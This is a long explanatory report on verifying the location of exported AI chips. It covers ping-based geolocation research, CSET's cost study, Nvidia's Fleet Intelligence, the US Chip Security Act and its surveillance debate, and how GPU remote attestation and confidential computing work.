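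In a test on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who made the program 1% faster would save about 29 ms, enough to hide a distance of 2,900 km from a distance check. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an attacker might speed up the program. They have not yet shown that the fingerprints stay stable as chips age, move or change temperature, or remain distinct among hundreds of thousands of chips.

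The other way to protect the key is a stronger enclosure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a secure processor inside a tamper-proof case around the AI chip. An attempt to extract the key could make the chip destroy itself. The design might take one to two years to develop, and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. Ordinary pings could start earlier if, as IAPS believes, manufacturers could add them through a firmware update.

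### What the verifier learns

A reply reveals to the landmark server which chip signed it, when the chip was switched on and connected, which internet address it used, and the farthest it can be from the server, but not what the chip is computing. The signature identifies the exact chip even when its location is vague. The internet address can also reveal the owner's network provider.

With several landmarks, the chip must be inside all of their circles. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured how much this helps on rented Nvidia chips. For one machine that the provider said was in Sofia, the smallest circle from 30 landmarks had a radius of 3,168 km. That ruled out nine false locations, from Sydney to New York, but not Reykjavik. Alpay and Alpay then used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement devices, to locate an Nvidia B200.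 They discarded one device that had reported an impossibly short delay. The remaining 168 placed the chip within 44 km of its declared data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. The closest device had a delay of 0.79 ms, which corresponds to 79 km.

The distance to the nearest landmark matters more than the number of landmarks. For an older V100 chip, 167 landmarks gave an accuracy of only 270 km, because the closest useful one was farther away. IAPS reports that recent methods have a median error below 10 km where landmarks are dense. That could be enough to pick out a data centre in the countryside, though probably not in a city with dozens of them.

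Alpay and Alpay also link the location to a fingerprint of the chip's internal delays, which any customer can measure without the manufacturer's help. This link is weaker than a signed ping. The RIPE Atlas devices timed replies from the host machine's network connection, while a separate program measured the chip, so the owner might be able to put the chip and the connection in different places. The fingerprint also weakens privacy, because a customer who rents the same chip twice might recognise it even if the cloud company hides its serial number.

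The frequency of pings determines how much the verifier learns. One ping on the day of installation shows only that the chip was there that day. With monthly pings, a smuggler has up to a month before the next check fails. Daily pings shorten that period but create 365 records a year for each chip, all signed with the same key. The records show when the owner moved the chip or changed its internet provider, and how often it was offline. If 5,000 chips reply through one connection, the records also show the approximate size of the cluster. IAPS lists finding large clusters as a possible use, since they may indicate AI model training. A competitor or foreign intelligence service would also find this information useful.

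Some designs disclose less. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that the chip could start the exchange itself, perhaps without identifying itself to the landmark. It would work out its own location and sign only a statement that it is in a permitted area. Zero-knowledge proofs might further limit what that statement reveals. The landmark would still see an internet address but would have no serial number or key to match with it. However, the verifier has to trust the chip's own timing and calculations, so the scheme depends much more on hardware that the owner cannot alter.

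### GPS, network estimates, inventories and inspections

GPS is far more precise than pings, with errors of roughly 3 to 100 metres. But its signals reach data centres poorly, and an attacker can imitate them. According to IAPS, researchers have done so with about $200 of equipment. The chip would have to determine its own location from these signals, so a dishonest owner would only need to deceive equipment in their own building.

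Network-based methods estimate a chip's location from internet addresses, nearby Wi-Fi networks or mobile phone masts. They can be accurate to about 50 to 500 metres under good conditions, but an owner can route traffic through another country to make the chip appear to be there. IAPS cites a successful attack on such a system that cost less than $120. These methods are good enough for a company that has nothing to hide or fears losing its licence, but they are weak against smugglers.

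Inventory software reports which chips a company has and their claimed locations. It costs little to run, but the owner may be able to edit the report or leave out a missing chip. A signature from the chip prevents some of this by showing that the chip exists and is working, but it can't show where the chip is without timing or another independent measurement.

Inspectors can check chips in person, but this takes staff and travel time, and inspectors can still be deceived. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, the scheme replaced servers that had already gone to China with non-working replicas that had copied labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald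 recommend that inspectors test whether equipment works, not just read its labels.

### The CSET study

In *Tracking AI Chips*, published in October 2026, Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared five categories of methods: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory tools and geolocation, which covers GPS, network-based estimates and pings. They judged each method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also not verifiable or accurate enough.

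The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how much each of the two methods would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. CSET concludes that the best system would probably combine pings with a small number of physical inspections. The simulation is fairly strong evidence that pings are the cheaper way to find diverted chips under many assumptions, but its results depend on how it represents owners who cheat or stop replying.

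Feldgoise said that pings have serious limitations and that the methods cannot stop all smuggling. Their main benefits would be to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. He called the amount of smuggling the extra cost would deter "unknowable". According to the study, BIS should initially let companies choose any method that meets the four criteria, so that they would not have to adopt pings.

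### Methods available within a year

In a September 2026 paper, Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that governments and companies could start using within about a year. They reached similar conclusions about pings and on-site inspections but were more positive about asking owners to send chips back.

| Method | Main weakness | Meets CSET's four criteria | Effectiveness according to Avellar and Grunewald |
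|---|---|---|---|
| Ping | No information before installation; stolen keys | Yes | High |
| On-site inspection | Cost; staged equipment | Yes | High |
| Return of randomly chosen chips | Replicas and swapped serial numbers | No (as mail-in inspection) | High |
| Video inspection | Staged or AI-generated footage | No | Medium |
| GPS or network-based estimate | Easy to fake | No | Not rated |
| Inventory software | The owner controls the report | No | Not rated |

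In a random return, BIS or an auditor would pick serial numbers from a registry and ask the owner to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. The deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. Data centres already replace failed processors, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips cited by Avellar and Grunewald. The method also works for chips without a suitable device key. CSET's security objection is reasonable, because an owner could put a false serial number on another chip, but embassy staff could check for this by switching on the returned chip and having it sign a number.

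Avellar and Grunewald suggest using several methods together. Pings would run continuously, and a suspicious result would lead to a video inspection or a visit. They describe pings as "not invasive", which is true in that nobody has to enter the data centre. However, the rating does not account for what a long series of signed records might reveal.

Pings can locate a chip only when it has power and a network connection, so they cannot track it on a ship or in a warehouse. US agencies have secretly put physical tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips and servers to detect smuggling routes to China, according to Outlook Business' *US Embeds Location Trackers in AI Chip Shipments*. These devices can track a package even if the chip is never switched on, but only until someone finds them or unpacks the server.

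A ping system costs little compared with the value of the chips. IAPS estimated in 2024 that several dozen landmark servers would be enough to cover the world, and that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, plus up to $1 million to develop the firmware. Even $12.5 million is only about 0.5% of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case, which were worth $2.5 billion.

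### Prototypes and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Avellar and Grunewald say developers have built a basic ping check for Nvidia's H100. Nvidia has since built its own version, which would estimate a chip's location from the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. An Nvidia official expected it to be about as accurate as other internet-based location services. That should be enough to distinguish distant countries, but perhaps not to tell which side of a border a chip is on.

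Data-centre operators who use the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, install a small program on each machine to send information to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia originally described the software as optional and read-only, meaning it can report on a chip but not change its settings. The company also said its chips contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. It has published the program's source code, so customers can check what the program collects.

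Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service monitors performance, temperature and faults, and lets operators group machines by location on a dashboard. It also checks that the chips are genuine and that nobody has altered their firmware. The chip signs measurements of its configuration, and Nvidia compares them with the expected values every day or when the operator asks. Nvidia supports this signed check only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The service can monitor older Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, but without the signature that makes a report difficult to fake. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers have diverted large numbers of both Hopper and Blackwell chips.

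Fleet Intelligence collects much more than a landmark server needs. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the serial number and unique identifier of each processor, the machine's name, its public and private internet addresses, its last start-up time, and the serial numbers of its disks. It also covers the operating system and memory use. Nvidia gives a practical reason for each item. For example, it uses a processor's serial number for warranty claims and inventories, and the public internet address for auditing and for tracing external access.

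Nvidia originally described this tool as optional, but it now requires certain foreign cloud companies to use it for export checks. Information an operator might have shared to get help with an overheating chip can now also support a government audit. This is a mild example of function creep, the use of a system for purposes beyond its original justification. A narrower program could have reported only a chip's signature and the delay to a few landmarks.

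## Proposed laws on chip tracking and the surveillance dispute

Nvidia requires some foreign cloud companies to prove where their chips are, but it does so by choice and could stop. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would legally require such checks for exported AI chips. Its supporters see it as a way to catch smugglers. Its critics include American trade groups and the Chinese government, and some fear it would turn chips into surveillance devices.

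On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The House could vote on it within days. Congress has passed such a bill every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often attach measures that might not pass on their own.

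Bill Huizenga, the Republican sponsor of the Chip Security Act, detailed the tracking scheme in June 2026 in the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The wording in the December bill may differ, because lawmakers have revised the Act several times.

### Chips and methods covered

The June amendment covers products under certain US export-control codes, mainly 3A090 (the most powerful AI chips) and 4A090 (computers that contain them). It applies only to products designed or marketed for data centres, which leaves out gaming cards, ordinary central processors and network switches. It also leaves out every chip inside the United States. The rules would apply when someone exports a chip, sends it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country.

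Each of these chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern". These destinations are the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China and Russia, and any others that the Commerce Department adds. The amendment accepts four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination
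- periodic attestations by a trusted company that it can account for all its chips
- pings from a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware
- any other method, or combination of methods, in which Commerce has "significant confidence"

In the company attestations, a company vouches for its chips, rather than a chip making signed statements about itself. The company must have its headquarters in the United States, belong to a company that does, or be one that Commerce considers reliable. The American company must also keep continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.

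Commerce could require different mechanisms by region and company. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia might only have to submit a statement, while a nearby Malaysian competitor would have to answer pings.

One weakness of the audits is that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a writer with no legal training. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move or replace the evidence. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that smugglers did much the same with replica servers.

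The amendment gives Commerce these deadlines, counted from the day the Act becomes law:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publish proposed rules for comment |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and require the mechanisms |
| 2 years, then yearly for three years | Assess whether chips need stronger mechanisms |
| 2 years after each assessment | Last date to require the stronger mechanisms |

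If Commerce used all the time available, it could still add stronger mechanisms seven years after the Act became law. Rehman considers these deadlines far too long but notes that Commerce could move faster.

### Reports and records

The final rule could require companies to tell BIS whenever a check cannot rule out that a chip has reached a forbidden country. Companies would first have a reasonable time to investigate or repair the mechanism. They could also have to report evidence of tampering, including attempts to fake a location. For example, if a chip in Jakarta missed a ping because a router had failed, its owner could fix the router so that the chip responded to the next ping. If the chip still didn't respond, the owner might have to report it.

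*The Chip Security Act*, an analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, describes an earlier version that required notifying Commerce when a chip's location changed or somebody detected it outside the place named in the licence application. A silent chip would not necessarily have met that condition, so the June trigger is better at catching smugglers who switch chips off. It would also lead to more reports about honest owners with broken equipment. Commerce could leave the duty out, because the amendment says only that the rule "may" include it.

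Reports of failures would concern a minority of chips, but Commerce could separately keep a record of all covered chips that includes "the location and current end-user of each such product". To maintain the record, it could demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing an exported chip. It could also verify a chip's ownership and location "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate".

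The amendment doesn't limit use of the record to export enforcement or set a date for deleting old entries. It applies the confidentiality rules of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law underlying US export controls. Those rules generally keep licensing and enforcement information from the public unless the Commerce Secretary decides releasing it is in the national interest. This protects an owner from competitors more than from other parts of the government. The amendment also extends that law's exemption from the usual procedures for challenging federal agency decisions in court. Commerce would still have to consult the public and privacy experts before making its rules.

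### How the bill changed

The idea began with a tougher plan by Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former physicist. In spring 2025 he proposed giving the Commerce Department six months to write rules on location verification, according to Reuters. Tech.co's *New Bipartisan Bill Takes Aim at Nvidia Chip Smuggling* reported that his plan would also have stopped chips from starting up without a proper licence.

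Huizenga introduced the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025, with Foster among the original cosponsors. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The House bill gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification but left out Foster's proposal to block chips from starting up. It also called for Commerce to study two more intrusive measures, workload verification (checking what a chip is computing) and changing how illegally acquired chips function.

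In July, a new draft from the US House of Representatives added on-site audits to the mechanisms companies could choose from. By the end of August, the amendment filed with the US House of Representatives (2025) set Commerce's deadline at a year, up from 180 days. Rehman assumes that pressure from the semiconductor industry explains the longer deadlines, which is plausible but unproven.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The committee's version required reliable checks on diversion "to the maximum extent practicable". The June amendment replaced this phrase with "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" that Commerce would send to Congress. This change would allow Commerce to weaken the requirement by recommending weak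 mechanisms.

In July, news reports predicted that the Senate's defence bill would include the Act and two other chip measures (Sen. Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would restrict chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December. Congressional leaders needed no further approvals after his, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

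Shepardson and Freifeld report that the three measures gained momentum after revelations about an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. US officials have accused her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang told Congress that he never gave her confidential information.

### Whether tracking is feasible

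The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in an interview with MIT Technology Review that November, Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the measures, according to Newsroom America's summary, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this".

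Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. That alone would be thin evidence, but Nvidia had already built Fleet Intelligence, which Huang described in his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee as a way to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). A year earlier, Nvidia had refused to say whether it could do that.

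The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". Trade associations want the technology validated "at a global deployment scale" before the law requires it. The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can test a system worldwide without first deploying it worldwide.

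Both sides are partly right. Engineers know how to time a signed reply, and the test results support that, but nobody has yet run such a system on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners were trying to defeat it. The Act does not depend on pings. A data centre with no outside connection could use audits instead, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out. The association's objection is therefore stronger against a mandate for pings than against the current bill.

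The government's costs also look small. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the committee's version would require $12 million in federal spending from 2026 to 2031. That averages $2 million a year, slightly less than Avellar and Grunewald's lowest estimate for running landmark servers, so CBO may have expected companies to pay for most of the checks.

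### Workload verification and foreign customers

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group for technology companies, has objected to workload verification in particular. A record of a foreign customer's computations might reveal to its rivals what products it is developing, whereas a location check would tell them little about its business. ITI also warns that the bill could damage foreign customers' trust in American hardware. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, similarly argues that poorly designed rules could erode the trust on which America's lead in semiconductors depends.

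The June amendment no longer mentions workload verification, which ITI had objected to. However, Commerce would still have to study "any other method" it considers appropriate for preventing the unauthorised use of chips, which could include workload verification. Commerce could later require the methods it had studied without another vote in Congress.

In June 2026 several companies signed a letter backing the bill and disputing the trade groups' claim that it would hurt exports, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Supporters argue that the United States could sell chips more freely to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia if it could see when they moved on to China. The amendment lends this argument some support because it directs Commerce to consider looser export controls for countries whose chips have the mechanisms. But it does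 not guarantee any country easier access, so foreign buyers would have to accept the checks before knowing whether they would benefit.

Commerce could also waive the requirements, but only if it found that they unduly burden US competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that its other powers could not deal with a large supply of foreign chips outside the rules. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

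### China and the H20

In July 2025 the US government allowed Nvidia to resume sales of the H20, a less powerful chip it had designed for China to comply with export controls. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors in the H20 and provide evidence. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its owner's controls.

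To explain its concern, the regulator said that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor in the H20. The Chip Security Act was still a bill at the time, so it could not have required one.

The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, also demanded convincing proof that the chips were secure, and a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV claimed that hardware backdoors could shut them down remotely. China had a commercial reason to discourage purchases, because it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. But American legislators were discussing features that would track chips or stop them from starting up, so China could reasonably ask whether the chips it was buying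 already had them.

Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later David Reber, its chief security officer, addressed US policymakers in a post on the company's website, writing that kill switches and backdoors would be a gift to hackers and hostile actors. He distinguished these features from optional software that a user controls, such as a service for finding a lost phone, and compared them to the Clipper chip, a US government encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in access for the authorities.

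Reber's argument is strong against remote shutdown, since a stolen command could disable a hospital's or a bank's computers. It is weaker against pings, which give a landmark server no way to control the chip or read its memory. Security specialists still object that any new service creates new points of attack. The chip's firmware would have to process messages from outside, and a bug in that code might let an attacker in. Attackers could also target the database of replies, which would show where large groups of AI chips are.

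The drafts address this risk only in part. CSIS notes that one version would require Commerce to ensure that the mechanisms do not introduce exploitable vulnerabilities. The June amendment requires Commerce to analyse new vulnerabilities when it studies stronger mechanisms and to prioritise confidentiality when it designs them, but it has no equally specific instruction for the first set of mechanisms. CSIS also found that the draft it examined does not specify what happens if someone compromises the protected chip area on which verification depends.

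Beijing continued to oppose the Act as it moved closer to passage. When senators planned to add the three chip measures to the defence bill in July 2026, China denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### Trackers hidden in shipments

US agencies have secretly put trackers in some chip shipments, which adds to the dispute. Reuters reported in August 2025 that agents chose shipments they considered at high risk of diversion to China, including Dell and Super Micro servers with Nvidia and AMD chips. They usually put the trackers in the packaging, but sometimes in the servers themselves. One 2024 shipment had large trackers on the shipping boxes and smaller ones hidden inside the packaging and the servers.

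Hiding trackers in shipments is a decades-old method. In 1985 customs agents with a search warrant intercepted a crate of equipment from Hughes Aircraft at Houston airport and hid a tracker in it. Smugglers know about the method, and court papers from a 2025 case quote one suspect telling another to look carefully for trackers.

Hidden trackers and the Act affect anonymity differently. Agents hide trackers only in shipments they suspect, and usually follow them only until someone unpacks them. The Act would cover every exported data-centre AI chip, possibly for years, including chips whose buyers nobody suspects. But owners would know about the tracking, and legislators could debate its limits.

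The trackers also made American assurances harder to trust. Xinhua, China's state news agency, accused the United States of turning the chip trade into a surveillance game. Nvidia could truthfully deny that its chips had a tracking function even when a government agent had hidden a tracker in the same server, but a customer who found the tracker would have little reason to care who had put it there.

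### Company data, coarse locations and existing telemetry

Supporters answer the surveillance objection partly by arguing that companies, not the government, would hold the data. This would be true of the raw replies in a ping system run by the manufacturer. But the June amendment does not specify who would run the landmark servers or keep their logs, and it allows Commerce to build its own record of every chip's location and user. Even without a new law, the separation is weak, because Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence supports audits by BIS and Huang told senators that the company was "firmly committed to sharing information" with the government. The government can still get data that companies hold, though it may need an extra step.

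A second answer is that location checks are coarse. A ping may show only that a chip is within a few hundred kilometres of Singapore, and what matters most under the Act is whether the chip has reached a forbidden country. But the government record would list individual chips with their locations and end users, so an inspector could identify an owner without a precise ping.

The Action Fund adds that a location check would need little technical change because chips already transmit extensive telemetry (automatic measurements such as temperature and power use). Google already tracks the locations of its own AI chips for security, two sources told Reuters. These facts show that tracking is practical, but they are less reassuring about privacy. Google is monitoring its own property in its own buildings, and an operator that sends temperature readings to a manufacturer has usually chosen to do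 so for support. The Act, by contrast, would give the US government access to information about other people's computers, often in another country. Foreign privacy laws might restrict this, so the amendment directs Commerce to clarify how its rules would apply where such laws exist.

### Remote disabling and finer tracking

Supporters could cite the June amendment's clause on kill switches as a safeguard. Under the clause, nothing in the Act "may be construed to direct the Secretary" to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. Similar wording covers mechanisms that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity, as well as location checks that would need physical changes to hardware.

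This clause means that the Act does not order Commerce to require kill switches, but it does not forbid it from doing so. The difference matters because the same list preserves the department's other enforcement powers under export-control law. Commerce already attaches conditions to export licences, and it could try to make a remote shutdown function one of them. A company that objected could cite the clause as evidence of what Congress wanted, but the exemption from ordinary court review would make that argument harder to use.

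No clause limits the precision of tracking either. Commerce could begin with yearly audits and move to daily pings with dense landmarks if it judged them appropriate after assessing costs, effects on performance and new vulnerabilities. It would have to report to Congress but would not need its approval for the change.

An actual ban would need different wording, for example that Commerce "shall not require" remote disabling, or that it may use location records only to enforce export controls. Some lawmakers instead want stricter rules. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require owners to have a licence to operate advanced chips. The system would verify the licence before a chip could connect.

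## How a chip proves its identity and its work

An inspector can rely on a chip's signed reply only if no other device could have produced the signature, and on a report about its firmware only if the owner could not have made it up. Data-centre chips already have remote attestation, which aims to meet both requirements. Nvidia built its version for cloud customers, who rent machines they cannot inspect and want evidence that a machine is genuine before sending it confidential data. A government checking exported chips has a similar problem, because it cannot see the machines either and may distrust whoever runs them.

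### The parties to a check

The usual vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), better known as RFC 9334. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued it as guidance. The device that has to prove something is called the attester, and the data it provides about itself is called evidence. A verifier examines the evidence and issues a result. A relying party, which may know nothing about chips, acts on that result.

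Suppose a hospital wants to analyse patient records on a rented AI chip. The chip is the attester, the hospital is the relying party, and a checking service is the verifier. The hospital sends the records only if the service reports that the chip passed. In an export check, the regulator would be the relying party.

The verifier also needs certificates that authenticate the chip's key, and reference values, which are the measurements that a correctly configured chip should produce. Nvidia issues the certificates, publishes the reference values and runs a verifier, so a customer who uses all three relies on Nvidia for the whole check.

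### A check, step by step

Nvidia publishes few specifications, so the researchers behind *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) worked out many of the details from the company's driver code and from experiments. A check of an H100 runs roughly as follows:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia fuses a secret device key into the chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, permanent code inside it loads the firmware, and the chip runs only firmware that carries Nvidia's signature. The chip also measures the firmware by calculating a hash, a short number that a fixed formula derives from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash.
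3. The chip mixes its fused secret with the firmware measurements to create a second pair of keys, the attestation keys. The device key signs a certificate for them.
4. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates, for the attestation key, the device, the Nvidia office that certified it, the chip model and Nvidia's root key. It uses its own stored copy of the root certificate, so a tampered driver cannot supply a false one. It also asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
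5. The chip returns a signed report that includes a fresh random number from the verifier. The report has 64 measurement records and gives the versions of the firmware and the driver, the program through which the server controls the chip.
6. The verifier downloads the reference values for those versions, checks Nvidia's signature on them and compares them with the report. If a measurement does not match, the chip fails.

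The random number shows that the chip signed the report after the verifier asked for it, but not when it took the measurements. Birkholz and colleagues note that a device may calculate the values long before it signs them. A chip that has run for three months may therefore sign some values that are three months old.

A chip that passes is genuine and has firmware and a driver that Nvidia recognises. The chip's report does not identify the customer's program, so the verifier also needs a report from the server's main processor. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), when the customer's virtual machine (an isolated simulated computer) launches, the processor signs a measurement of the software in it. The verifier checks both reports together. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how a cloud company could extend this to attest which AI model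 produced an answer.

### What a check discloses

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in the result that a relying party receives. Nvidia's own service, which can act as the verifier, has more information because it also receives the request and the chip's certificates.

| Question | Result sent to the relying party | Nvidia's service |
|---|---|---|
| Which chip? | Hardware model and a unique ID | Also the certificates that identify the chip |
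| When? | After the random number was chosen | Time of the request |
| From where? | No location field | Internet address |
| Running what? | Driver and firmware versions; whether secure start-up and debugging are on | Also the individual measurements |
| Connected to what? | Optional list of links to switches | The same list |

Switches connect the AI chips inside a server, so the links to switches could show more than the design of one machine. Anyone who has results from several chips may be able to work out which of them share a server or rack.

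The hospital in the example needs to know only that the chip is genuine and unaltered, so it does not need the chip's permanent ID. The privacy section of RFC 9334 warns that evidence can reveal much about a device's internal state and possibly about its users. For instance, an attacker who learns that a chip runs old firmware also learns which known weaknesses to try. The RFC advises devices to send evidence only to verifiers they trust, and suggests that a device could first ask the verifier to attest itself.

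*Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS* (Ounsworth, Tschofenig and Lehmann, 2026) argues that RFC 9334 considers "only in passing" that the verifier or the relying party might misuse attestation to extract information. The draft, which the IETF has not adopted as a standard, separates identifiers, such as serial numbers and public keys, from fingerprints, which are combinations of details that single out a device. Version numbers that thousands of chips share can become a fingerprint when an observer combines enough of them.

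The draft recommends that a verifier tell the relying party as little as possible, for example that a chip meets the required baseline, without listing its software. A relying party that needs an identifier should get a different one from other recipients, so that they cannot compare records. The published list of fields places no such restriction on Nvidia's unique ID. Ounsworth and colleagues accept, however, that the verifier must see enough detail to do its job, so their measures would protect a chip's owner from the hospital more than from Nvidia.

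### What Nvidia can keep

Nvidia states in its privacy notice for the checking service that it collects internet addresses and certificates that uniquely identify each chip. It uses them to provide the service and for security, debugging and troubleshooting, and deletes them when it no longer needs them. The notice sets no limit on how long Nvidia can keep them, and security is a broad enough purpose to justify keeping records for years.

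Nvidia (2025) describes the data slightly differently in its terms for the research version of the service, listing the chip's "unique identity key pair" among the data. A key pair includes the private key, which should never leave the chip. The wording is probably a drafting mistake, since the verifier needs only the public key, but a contract that governs the collection of identifying data should not be open to the reading that Nvidia collects the private key.

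Nvidia could use sales records to trace a certificate to the chip's buyer, though not necessarily to the customer who rented the chip. But the service also works with Nvidia's access-management system, so a request from a logged-in customer would include an account name. Because a protected session begins with a check, a series of requests could show how often someone used a chip for confidential work, and from which network.

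Customers can run the verifier on their own machines, although Nvidia's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends the cloud service. A local verifier keeps the measurements from Nvidia, but it still asks Nvidia whether each certificate, including the chip's own, has been revoked, and it downloads reference values for particular software versions. Nvidia can therefore see which chip somebody is checking and roughly what software it runs.

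Choosing another company's verifier does not avoid Nvidia either. Intel offers a service that checks the report from Intel's processor, forwards the AI chip's evidence to Nvidia's service and combines the two results. Nvidia then probably sees Intel's internet address instead of the customer's, which is a modest gain in privacy, but Intel also has a record of the check.

Nvidia's service runs inside an attested protected environment, so a customer can ask it for evidence that it is running the expected program, much as RFC 9334 suggests. That evidence cannot stop Nvidia from collecting data if the program openly does so.

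Revocation also gives the manufacturer some power over chips it has sold. If Nvidia revoked a chip's certificate, the chip would fail later checks, and careful customers would refuse to use it for confidential work. Revocation is much weaker than a kill switch, since the chip could still run ordinary programs. But if a law required a valid attestation, revocation could make the chip unusable in practice.

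### Private data on an identifiable machine

What Nvidia calls confidential computing combines attestation with encryption, which keeps the machine's operator from reading the customer's data while the chip works on it. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, this protects the prompts, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its intermediate calculations and the generated text on a Blackwell server.

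*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that technicians usually reach a server through a separate management processor, which can list its chips and their performance. In confidential mode, the chip gives that processor only anonymous information about its health. But before it handles any confidential data, it presents a verifier with a permanent, certified identity. A manufacturer in another country therefore learns exactly which chip it is, while the owner's technicians learn less about it than they normally would.

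A customer needs proof that a genuine chip holds the data, and the present system provides it by identifying the particular chip. RFC 9334 mentions an alternative in which a device shows only that it belongs to a large group.

The encryption is also incomplete. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* reports an attempt to read about 4.2 million locations through which software can control an H100. Turning protection on cut the share that returned a non-zero value from 7.94% to 0.02%, which left 1,042 locations whose purpose Nvidia has not fully documented. The paper also reports unencrypted details about commands passing between processor and chip, and delays that depended on the amount of data. An operator who can't read a customer's data might still be able to infer something about the work.

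Confidential computing can help a regulator who distrusts the data-centre operator, because it is already designed to protect against a malicious operator. It is less useful when the regulator distrusts the customer, because the encryption hides evidence of what the customer did.

### Reporting the amount of computation

Regulators use computation as a rough guide to an AI model's capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order, revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. Developers report their own totals, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the EU nor the United States had established an independent technical way to verify them.

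Cloud companies could calculate a total for each customer from billing and usage records. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that they report it to BIS twice a year, using this formula:

computation = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

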